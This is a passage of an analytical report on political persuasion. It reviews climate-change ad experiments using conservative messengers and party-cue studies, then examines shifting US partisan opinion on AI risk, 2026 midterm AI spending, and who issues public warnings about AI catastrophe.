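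The researchers chose two competitive congressional districts, Missouri's 2nd, near St. Louis, and Georgia's 7th, near Atlanta. They expected residents to be easier to persuade there because those residents were used to hearing other views. They randomly chose which ZIP codes within the districts would receive the ads, and surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign. From July 19 to August 20, 2019, the videos ran on Facebook, YouTube and other websites in the selected ZIP codes, where people received about seven on average. The researchers then surveyed a different 1,600 people, half of them in ZIP codes that received the ads.

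In *How Trusted Messengers in Digital Ads Can Overcome Climate Change Skepticism*, Etter-Krause (2021) describes how her company, which ran the ads, used voter files and statistical models to target people in those areas who were neither convinced about climate change nor firmly opposed. The company also built these models into the polling. The results therefore apply to voters who looked persuadable in two mixed districts. Republicans in safe Republican seats may respond differently.

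The design has an advantage over the lecture studies at evangelical colleges. The survey did not come straight after a video, so respondents had less chance to guess which answers the researchers hoped for. The study also had a comparison group.

### How certain are the gaps?

The second survey included 540 Republicans and 418 Democrats. The table shows the percentages that The Journalist's Resource reports, with a rough 95% interval for each gap.

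| Respondents | Belief | Treated areas | Untreated areas | Gap in points | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Global warming is real | 40% | 33% | 7 | −1 to 15 |
| Republicans | Humans cause it | 29% | 19% | 10 | 3 to 17 |
| Republicans | It will harm future generations | 41% | 25% | 16 | 8 to 24 |
| Democrats | Global warming is real | 93% | 87% | 6 | 0 to 12 |
| Democrats | Humans cause it | 85% | 76% | 9 | 1 to 17 |

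The intervals assume that half of each party's respondents lived in treated areas, which means 270 Republicans in each group. For the first row, the calculation is:

standard error = √(0.40 × 0.60 / 270 + 0.33 × 0.67 / 270) ≈ 0.041, or 4.1 points

interval = 7 ± (1.96 × 4.1) ≈ −1 to 15

Chance could explain the gap on whether warming is real, but it is a poor explanation for the gap on whether warming will do at least a moderate amount of harm to future generations.

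Etter-Krause reports increases among Republicans of 7, 10 and 16 points on these three questions, which exactly match the gaps in the table. Either the researchers did not adjust for differences that existed before the campaign, or the adjustment made little difference, or the published percentages already include it. She also reports increases of 11 points in how important the issue is to people, 13 in worry and 12 in expected personal harm. With 270 people per group, the margin of error on a gap is at most about 8.4 points, so these three increases are also larger than chance alone would usually produce. But the same people answered all six questions, so the six results are not independent.

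The true uncertainty is greater, because the researchers randomly assigned ZIP codes and not individuals. Neighbors tend to resemble each other, so ten Republicans from one ZIP code provide less information than ten from different places. The usual correction widens each interval by a factor that depends on the number of respondents per ZIP code (m) and how similar they are (ρ, on a scale where 0 means no more alike than strangers). Suppose the 540 Republicans came from 54 ZIP codes, ten from each, and ρ was 0.05 (invented figures):

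√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ) = √(1 + 9 × 0.05) ≈ 1.2

The three Republican intervals would then be −3 to 17, 1 to 19 and 7 to 25. The interval for human causation would include zero if ρ were slightly above 0.1, but the interval for future generations would still exclude zero if ρ were 0.3.

Because the number of ZIP codes was limited, residents of the treated areas could also have been more convinced before the campaign began. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the gap in the first survey from the gap in the second, but doing so adds the first survey's sampling error to the second's. If both surveys had the same number of Republicans, the confidence intervals would be about 1.4 times as wide, and the 10-point gap on human causation would have a margin of error of about 10 points, even before accounting for the limited number of ZIP codes.

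Accounts of the study also differ on what some figures compare. National Observer describes the 13-point increase in worry as a change from before the campaign. Unlike a gap between treated and untreated areas, such a change could partly reflect events that summer unrelated to the ads.

### Democrats changed almost as much

The Democrats' gaps of 6 and 9 points are nearly as large as the Republicans' gaps of 7 and 10 on the same questions, although the campaign was aimed at conservatives and most Democrats already accepted climate science. The distance between the parties on whether warming is real was therefore almost the same with and without the ads:

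treated areas: 93 − 40 = 53 points

untreated areas: 87 − 33 = 54 points

The videos may also have persuaded Democrats who saw them, in which case conservative speakers would not be especially persuasive to conservatives, at least on these two questions. Or people of both parties in the treated ZIP codes may already have been more convinced, in which case the ads did less than the table suggests. The 16-point gap is harder to explain in either of these ways, because The Journalist's Resource mentions increases among Democrats only on the other two questions. It is the study's best evidence that the ads influenced skeptical Republicans in particular.

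The effect is also surprisingly large for an ad campaign. The gap is an average over everyone surveyed in the treated areas, including people who ignored the videos. If only half of them had paid attention (an invented figure), the share of those viewers who expected harm would have had to rise by 32 points. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 40 field experiments on political campaigning that estimated an average persuasive effect of zero. Climate ads may have more potential to persuade than ads about candidates, since many voters have already chosen a candidate. Even so, a repeat of the study would probably find a smaller effect. An independent team should run it, because the original researchers helped develop the videos they tested.

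### The speakers and the script

People in the treated areas could see all four speakers, while people elsewhere saw no ads from the campaign. The study therefore can't show whether Keys had more effect than Inglis, or whether the speaker's identity mattered at all. In Motta's experiment, a scientist who made the security argument did about as well as a soldier. A liberal who read the New Climate Voices scripts might also have done as well as the conservatives. To test this, researchers would need another set of ZIP codes where a Democratic politician delivered the same words.

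Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) ran an experiment of this kind on immigration. Participants heard speeches for and against immigrants by both Barack Obama and Donald Trump, or an actor's recordings of the same speeches. When the presidents delivered an unexpected message to members of their own party, they changed people's beliefs more than the actor did with the same words. This supports the idea behind unexpected messengers, but a president has far more standing in his party than Inglis, who had been out of Congress for more than eight years when his ads ran.

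*Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* varied the party of the person providing information about solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. Most voters have heard little about it. On scales from 0 to 10, Republicans trusted a Republican messenger about one point more than a Democratic one, but their support for geoengineering was only 0.37 points higher when the messenger was Republican (3.85 compared with 3.48).

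### When party leaders say the opposite

Republicans who saw the ads in 2019 had a president who called climate change a hoax. If loyalty to a leader makes people unreceptive to arguments against his position, such a campaign is unlikely to work. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested whether loyalty has this effect in a survey experiment with more than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden, which they describe in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*.

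Each participant gave an opinion on five of 24 policy issues, such as tariffs, foreign aid and the death penalty. Before answering, participants saw their leader's position, an argument against it, both or neither. For example, some Trump voters read that the CIA had concluded that waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some of them also read that Trump supported waterboarding. The researchers could then compare how the argument affected people who had just read the leader's position and people who had not.

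| What people saw | Average agreement with the argument's side, from 1 to 7 (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4.0 |
| Argument only | 4.4 |
| Leader's opposing position only | 3.5 |
| Both | 3.9 |

In this example, the argument adds 0.4 points whether or not people know that their leader disagrees. If loyalty had blocked the argument, the last figure would be 3.5. The actual results resembled the example across issues and demographic groups. *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (Brailey and Kelly, 2024) reanalyzed the data and confirmed the finding.

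An argument can shift people's views and still be outweighed by their leaders' positions. In the example, people who saw both messages ended up at 3.9, below the 4.0 of people who saw nothing. In the real experiment, too, the leaders' positions often had more influence than the arguments. A climate ad may therefore move Republicans toward concern while their party's leaders move them further in the other direction.

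The leaders' side was also weaker than it is in politics. MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) notes that participants saw the leader's position without the justifications and talking points that partisan media usually supply. The same press release claims that party cues work because they contain useful information, not because of blind loyalty. The experiment doesn't establish that, because people could follow a leader out of loyalty and still give some weight to an argument against him.

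### Trump's endorsement of COVID-19 vaccines

Larsen and his co-authors tested an unexpected message from a party's own leader and measured what people did afterward instead of what they said. In October 2021, unvaccinated Americans were disproportionately Republican. In a survey late that summer, 40% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in Trump's advice on the vaccine, 23% in their own doctor's, and 11% in the scientific community's. Trump had recommended vaccination in an interview on Fox News but had done little to publicize his support. The researchers turned the interview into a 27-second ad and spent nearly $100,000 to show it on YouTube.

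The researchers randomly assigned 2,168 counties, all with vaccination rates of 50% or less, to be shown the ad or not. It ran for 18 days and reached about 6 million people, who saw it twice on average. Vaccinations rose by an estimated 103 more in the average treated county than in the untreated ones. Over the 1,014 treated counties with usable data, that comes to about 104,000 additional vaccinations, or roughly one for every dollar spent.

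The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of about 79 and a 95% interval from 52 fewer vaccinations per county to 257 more. The researchers report a one-tailed p-value of 0.097, arguing that the ad could not plausibly have put anyone off. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.19. But *Endorsements vs. information* reports that in October 2020, a Trump endorsement reduced people's intention to get vaccinated by more than 9 points on average. Those participants came from the general public, whereas the 2021 ad ran mostly in areas that had voted for Trump, so harm was less likely there but still possible.

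The main analysis also departs from the preregistered plan, because after the campaign the researchers added a control for faster growth of vaccination counts in more populous counties. When they measured the share of residents vaccinated and gave larger counties more weight, the effect was no longer significant even by their own standard. They acknowledge that any effect may not have come from the messenger, since another well-made ad might have worked as well.

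If the estimate is right, about one viewer in 60 got vaccinated because of the ad. That would be an excellent return on $100,000, but the effect is much smaller than the 16-point change in the climate study. Persuading people to get vaccinated is harder than changing their answers in a survey, and many viewers must have been vaccinated already.

The ad seems to have worked better where Trump had less support. Counties where he had won less than 69.4% of the vote in 2016 gained about 259 more vaccinations on average than counties where he had won more, although this difference is also uncertain. Crowds of his strongest supporters booed when he endorsed vaccines that year. If even Trump could not persuade the most committed Republicans, campaigners have some reason to concentrate on mixed areas, as the climate researchers did.

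Other experiments had mixed results on how much Trump's endorsement added. Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, showed 387 unvaccinated Trump voters a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine, an expert presenting facts, or neither. Those who saw Trump were 85% more likely than the control group to say they intended to get vaccinated rather than that they did not. But *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy*, a randomized trial with unvaccinated people in April 2021, found that his endorsement was not clearly more effective than all the alternatives.

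### Whether the effects last, and whether they reach policy

Goldberg and his co-authors did not survey people again months later, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. None of the six reported increases was in support for a climate policy. Worry usually predicts policy support well, but someone who has just become worried because of an ad may differ from someone who has worried for years.

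Evidence from other subjects on whether opinion changes last is moderately encouraging. Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, concluded from 20 survey experiments that information changes political opinions slightly and that the changes persist.

A longer test in everyday conditions had mixed results. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded video creators, whose subjects included climate change, from August to December 2024. Participants who could earn $20 for passing each of nine quizzes watched 11 to 15 videos per creator, about 55 to 75 in total. Shortly before the election, their policy views were about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those of people who followed nonpolitical creators. This difference had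 weakened by January, but their donations still favored liberal causes over conservative ones by about 10 points more than the comparison group's did.

In the same units, the 16-point gap in the climate study is about 0.34 standard deviations, from roughly seven ads. The two studies measured different opinions, but the contrast between their results is another reason to suspect that 16 points is an overestimate.

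Creators who rarely discussed politics seem to have been more persuasive per political video than those who discussed it constantly, and their followers rated them more trustworthy. A climate campaign might therefore do better with someone skeptics already watch for other reasons than with a retired politician they see for 30 seconds.

### Field tests since 2025

Newer climate studies leave the question of conservative speakers open. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) reports brief doorstep conversations with 158 US residents. If they were split into two equal groups, the difference between the groups on a yes-or-no question would have a margin of error of up to 16 points, so the study could reliably detect only very large effects. J-PAL's *Climate Action Outreach by Democrats in an Online Network in the USA* describes a much larger experiment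 on how Democrats try to persuade others to email Congress. The people they contacted included 3,002 Republicans, but all of them already believed that humans cause climate change. In June 2025 the Environmental Voter Project (2025) randomly assigned more than 140,000 New York City voters to receive ads and phone calls or to a control group, but it chose people who already cared about the climate, and its goal was to get them to vote.

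A large survey experiment casts doubt on whether Republicans need their own climate messages. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten messaging strategies on 13,544 people. Most strategies changed attitudes by 1 to 4 points, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans, and none increased donations to environmental causes. The researchers plan to test the most effective ones in field experiments, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*.

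Advertisers who run such ads on social media also have to consider the comments underneath. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026) describes a Facebook field experiment in which about a million people saw posts from a racial justice organization with supportive comments, hostile comments, a mixture or none. Hostile comments increased clicks on the organization's link by 15% compared with no comments. But in a separate survey experiment, similar comments made people's views less progressive and reduced donations to the organization by 7.2%. Climate ads with a Republican speaker could easily attract hostile comments too, and an advertiser who counted only clicks would think the comments had helped.

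## Where the parties and the public stand on AI risk

The Republicans who saw climate ads in 2019 belonged to the party more skeptical about climate change, but until recently Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI. In 2023, 59% of Republicans said that AI's growing use in daily life made them more concerned than excited, compared with 46% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). By June 2026, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans.

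### Three years of the same questions

Pew has asked this question every year since 2021. The table shows the share in each party who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | −13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | +7 |

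The difference between the parties has swung by 20 points since 2023. Republican concern fell by 10 points, 9 of them by June 2025, while the whole Democratic increase came after 2024. Pew finished its 2026 survey about three months before President Trump called warnings about AI a hoax, so that remark can't explain the reversal.

Trump's return to office may explain part of this change. Republicans may worry less about a technology when their own party oversees it, much as their confidence in the military rose once he was back. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of all adults (Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025)). Democrats may have become warier because the other party is now in charge. Trump's return can't explain the whole change, because Republican concern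 began to fall in 2024, when Joe Biden was still president.

Concern changed mostly among people with strong political leanings. It rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but hardly changed among moderates in both parties. Zaller's model predicts this if strong liberals and conservatives hear the most from their leaders.

Liberals are now more concerned than conservatives about AI ending humanity, and the gap seems to come almost entirely from liberals becoming much more worried. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it barely changed, from 45% to 44% (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*).

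### General worry, catastrophe and regulation

Worrying about AI, believing it could cause a catastrophe and supporting regulation are different things, as they are with climate change. The table combines Pew's question with four other polls from 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September survey. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll from the same month, with results broken down by 2024 presidential vote instead of party. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results from a panel interviewed in early spring and again in summer. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

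| Outcome | Answer | Poll in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General worry | More concerned than excited | Pew, June | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| General worry | AI is bad for society | ABC, October | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| General worry | AI risks are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Catastrophe | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, September | 72% | 61% | 11 |
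| Catastrophe | High risk of human extinction | ABC, October | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Regulation | Pause development | Politico, September | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Regulation | Government has done too little | Annenberg, June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Regulation | Government is not doing enough | ABC, October | 80% | 54% | 26 |

The percentages in every row are higher for Democrats than for Republicans, but most Republicans still want more regulation and see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. The 16-point gap on extinction is too large to be sampling error. Even if this was one of the questions ABC asked only half the sample, the margin of error on the gap would be about 7 points.

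Majorities in both parties say the government has done too little about AI, and a ScienceBlog article quotes an Annenberg analyst, Shawn Patterson Jr., as saying that demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue". But the 22-point gap between the parties is about as wide as their gap on the causes of global warming in 2001.

Questions that count mild worry hide the difference between the parties. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026) found that about 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats in July 2026 thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. The parties also nearly agree on specific safeguards. In a survey of 1,007 likely voters described in Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026), 72% of each party favored mandatory safety tests before release, and 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch.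 Few people would object to an off switch in the abstract, but support could divide quickly if one party put the idea in a bill, as support for fictional climate policies did in Van Boven's experiment.

One poll from early 2026 shows the right as the more fearful side. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 58% of Republicans were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. If Republicans made up 43% of the sample (an assumption), everyone else averaged about 47%:

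(52 − 0.43 × 58) / 0.57 ≈ 47%

By October, ABC found Republicans much less likely than Democrats to see a high risk of extinction. Republicans may have changed their minds in between, but the questions are too different to establish that. Losing control to machines is not the same as extinction, and someone can worry a lot about an outcome without considering it a high risk.

Worry about extinction also doesn't make AI a priority for most voters. In a June 2026 survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Similarly, most voters favor action on climate change but rank it low among their priorities.

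### Trump's "hoax" and his accord

In mid-September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, Trump rejected their warnings in a series of posts. He wrote that the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity was "a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy*). He compared the warnings to the "Global Warming Scam" and accused Democrats of promoting them, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. Republicans who read the posts learned their leader's position and were also told that the fear belonged to Democrats.

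Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, repeated the word "hoax" but told reporters that he meant the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years (Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*). At the end of the month, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI but also signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on policing themselves. The accord seems to acknowledge that AI poses some risk, so a Republican voter could reasonably conclude from Trump either that the risk is a hoax or that it is real.

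There is little sign so far that the posts turned Republicans against regulation. The share of Republicans who said the government had done too little was 53% in Annenberg's spring survey and 58% in its summer survey. In October, after the posts, ABC asked a slightly different question and found 54%. The four-point difference from Annenberg's summer result means very little because the polls came from different pollsters. A bigger effect could still appear as more Republicans hear the message.

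Trump's own supporters are split on his record. ABC found that 80% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approve of how he handles AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. MAGA supporters make up about six in ten Republicans, so overall approval in the party is about 68%:

0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 49 ≈ 68%

Data centers are a better test of Trump's influence, because Annenberg asked mostly the same people the same question twice. Trump has strongly supported building these large computing sites. Yet in the about four months between the surveys, opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans, slightly more than the increase from 57% to 69% among Democrats. People may need less guidance from a president about a nearby building or their electricity bill than about whether a future machine could kill them.

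### Other signals from both parties

Many prominent Republicans disagree with Trump about AI. The Daily Herald reports that Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri have argued that AI's rapid growth could damage the party's populist appeal. Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September 2026. Republican critics have mostly stressed lost jobs, harm to teenagers from chatbots and the cost of electricity, rather than human extinction.

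In Congress, the main fight has been over whether Washington should stop states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against such a ban in 2025, but House Majority Leader Steve Scalise later showed interest in reviving it (Institute for Family Studies). Trump signed an order against state AI laws that December. Other Republicans have worked on federal rules, including Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee with her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (Institute for Family Studies, 2026). Republicans who followed the debate would hear disagreements among their party's leaders, much as newspaper readers once did on climate change.

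The Democratic position on AI was vague at first but has become clearer. When Republicans tried again to block state AI laws in late 2025, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries avoided taking a stance (Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*). Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, has signed AI bills. In September 2026, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland called for mandatory safeguards and testing (Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*). Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

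Sanders also headlined an event in Washington with Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, where both called for human control of AI. By appearing together, they signaled to audiences that concern about AI crosses party lines, which Trump denied in posts on almost the same day. Neither man speaks for his side's leadership, though, so audiences may see each as a lone dissenter.

Voters have not settled on which party to trust with AI. When Fox News (2026) made voters choose one party to handle it in April 2026, 51% picked Democrats and 46% Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. An ABC poll in October let people reject both parties, and 49% did, while 26% preferred Democrats and 19% Republicans. AI looks like an ordinary party issue when voters have to choose, but the ABC result suggests that half the public has no party to follow on it.

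### AI in the midterms

Two networks of political committees focused on AI spent heavily in the 2026 elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which wants more oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

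Each network backed both Democrats and Republicans. Their most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
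|---|---|---|
| Position on AI rules | Lighter | Stricter |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (two races not yet called) | 10 |

The networks' winning percentages, 85% and 59%, don't show that voters preferred lighter rules. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, and most of those it backed in competitive races lost (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). The losers included Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws. Both networks mostly stayed out of the general election. By one count of federal filings, they spent $50.7 million in the primaries but put only 5%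 of their direct spending into contested general-election races (HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

Candidates did more than the networks to make AI a partisan issue. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used voters' unease about data centers in campaigns that unseated Republicans, and Democrats in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania did the same (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Democrats won decisively across the country, including the House, but they also won in places where AI was hardly an issue, so the results can't show how many votes it changed.

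The exit polls don't settle this either. In one, 56% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, whereas only 6% had named AI as a top issue in June. Voters heard much more about AI in between. But people readily agree that something mattered when a pollster mentions it, and the exit poll combined AI with data centers, which can raise voters' electricity bills whether or not AI threatens humanity.

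Democratic leaders have reason to keep attacking the AI industry. The attacks fit the party's usual complaints about billionaires and the cost of living, as Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* observed after Democrats who campaigned on AI limits won in November 2025. A year later, Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the House progressives, said the new majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts promised subpoenas.

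### No experiment with party labels

A short search of preprints and political science journals from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that attributed the same AI policy or warning to different parties or their leaders, though it may have missed one.

The closest experiment concerned trust in a chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message saying that the system was biased against their party. ChatGPT persuaded them 28% less than it persuaded a control group, and they argued back more. Telling people that an AI system is biased against their party can therefore weaken its influence, but the experiment did not test who can persuade people that such systems are dangerous.

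Three other studies address related questions. An Institute for Family Studies survey found that 60% of voters agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV about the duties of people who build AI, and 44% with Hawley's claim that AI works against ordinary workers. Voters agreed least with a statement by Andreessen. Each man made a different argument, so the results can't separate the speaker's effect from the argument's. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), American Democrats were more likely than other respondents to support four kinds of moderation of AI, including for safety. The paper attributes this partly to party leaders, but people whose values make them want such rules may be more likely to become Democrats. A registered experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which ran until November 2026, asked people to think about different identities,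 such as their economic one, before dividing $100 among four organizations. It didn't vary party cues.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could describe one bill that requires safety tests before release and say that Republicans, Democrats, both parties or nobody in particular had proposed it. The last version would show whether a label attracts people or drives them away, which the 2014 climate experiment could not. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in support between two versions, they would need about 390 Republicans for each:

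2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.10² ≈ 390

Testing four versions would require nearly 1,600 Republicans, which a large online panel could supply. The results would be most useful soon, while many voters still don't know where the parties stand on AI risk.

### Closer to 1997 than to 2026

AI has become a party issue in the United States, though a much milder one than climate change. The party gaps on AI in 2026 range from 7 to 26 points. On warming, strong partisans were 5 points apart before Clinton's 1997 campaign and 18 points apart after it. Comparing gaps across different questions is rough, but the AI gaps look more like the climate gaps between 1998 and 2001 than like today's divide over what causes warming.

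Agreement on what to do is also much wider on AI than on climate change. In 2026, 31% of Republicans wanted more climate policy, while over half wanted more regulation of AI. Republican leaders are still divided on AI. The 99-to-1 vote shows that nearly all of the party's senators were willing to oppose the industry on at least one question.

In other ways AI is further along toward a partisan split than climate change was in 1997. No Republican then had Trump's hold on the party, and he has already given his voters a name for the issue and a party to blame. People have also spent decades dividing by party over the scientific warning about climate change, and Trump has told them that the warning about AI is another one like it. Answers to Pew's question swung 20 points in only three years.

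The gap may widen in the next Congress. If House Democrats hold the hearings they have promised, Republicans will hear many more warnings about AI from the other party. Merkley and Stecula's findings suggest that this will make some Republicans more skeptical, especially if few in their own party give similar warnings.

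## Who could carry warnings about AI, and to whom

Republican critics of AI have mostly talked about jobs, children and electricity bills, so people outside elected office have done most of the warning about catastrophe. They include scientists, company heads, engineers, clergy, a retired admiral and two conservative broadcasters. Research on climate messengers can help predict which of them might convince skeptics, but only if climate change and AI are alike in the relevant ways.

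### Who warns of catastrophe now

In May 2023, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to TIME. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, also signed it. He had recently left Google, partly to speak freely about the dangers.

A more varied group signed the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from technology, organized it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reproduces the text. The release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names the first signatories. The institute's website now dates the release to March 2026.

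Employees of the AI companies published a third statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes their request to the US government.

| Statement | What the signatories want | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | The world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority | Hinton; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
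| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it | Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer; broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck; retired admiral Mike Mullen; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US government help in building tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary | Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; more than 1,200 others at AI companies |

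Mullen chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents George W. Bush and Obama, as Futurism's *Steves Unite* notes. The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) reports that Bannon and Beck did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them about the statement. Bannon has since campaigned on the issue with Bernie Sanders. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organization, told its audience who had signed the statement.

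The employees asked for less than the 2025 signatories did. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the employees want the ability to brake, not a pause, and that they disagree among themselves. akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day it appeared, when it had 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, and 267 did not give their names. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures a few days later.

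Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, to AI in May 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compares it to what Pope Francis did for climate change. Leo wants AI to be "disarmed" and opposes letting it make irreversible, lethal decisions, according to PBS News' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*. This warning is about how people use AI in war, not about AI escaping human control. Two evangelical pastors with ties to Donald Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, came closer to warning about loss of control in May 2025, when they urged him in an open letter not to allow smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control.

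### Whom people trust on AI

Americans trust researchers about twice as much as chief executives to tell the truth about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The table shows results for about 1,000 US adults from Edelman's October 2025 survey, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads*.

| Source | Trust it to tell the truth about generative AI |
|---|---|
| My friends and family | 71% |
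| Someone like me | 68% |
| Scientists or AI researchers | 53% |
| My own CEO (employees only) | 50% |
| CEOs in general | 27% |
| Government leaders | 24% |

Edelman did not break these answers down by party. The question also covers everything a person might say about AI, including sales talk. Someone who distrusts a chief executive's promises might still believe him when he admits that his product is dangerous.

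Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025) found that 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, with similar support across party lines, while 50% trusted technology companies and 35% the federal government. Axios' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* (2024) reported lower and more partisan trust in AI companies, at 38% among Democrats, 25% among independents and 24% among Republicans. At least in early 2024, then, a company head warning about AI would have started with less trust among Republicans than among Democrats.

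In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), national samples of more than 1,500 adults rated AI scientists and climate scientists on 13 traits from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favorable.

| Rating | Climate scientists, Nov. 2023 | AI scientists, Feb. 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 2.97 |
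| Share my values | 3.31 | 2.67 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.33 |
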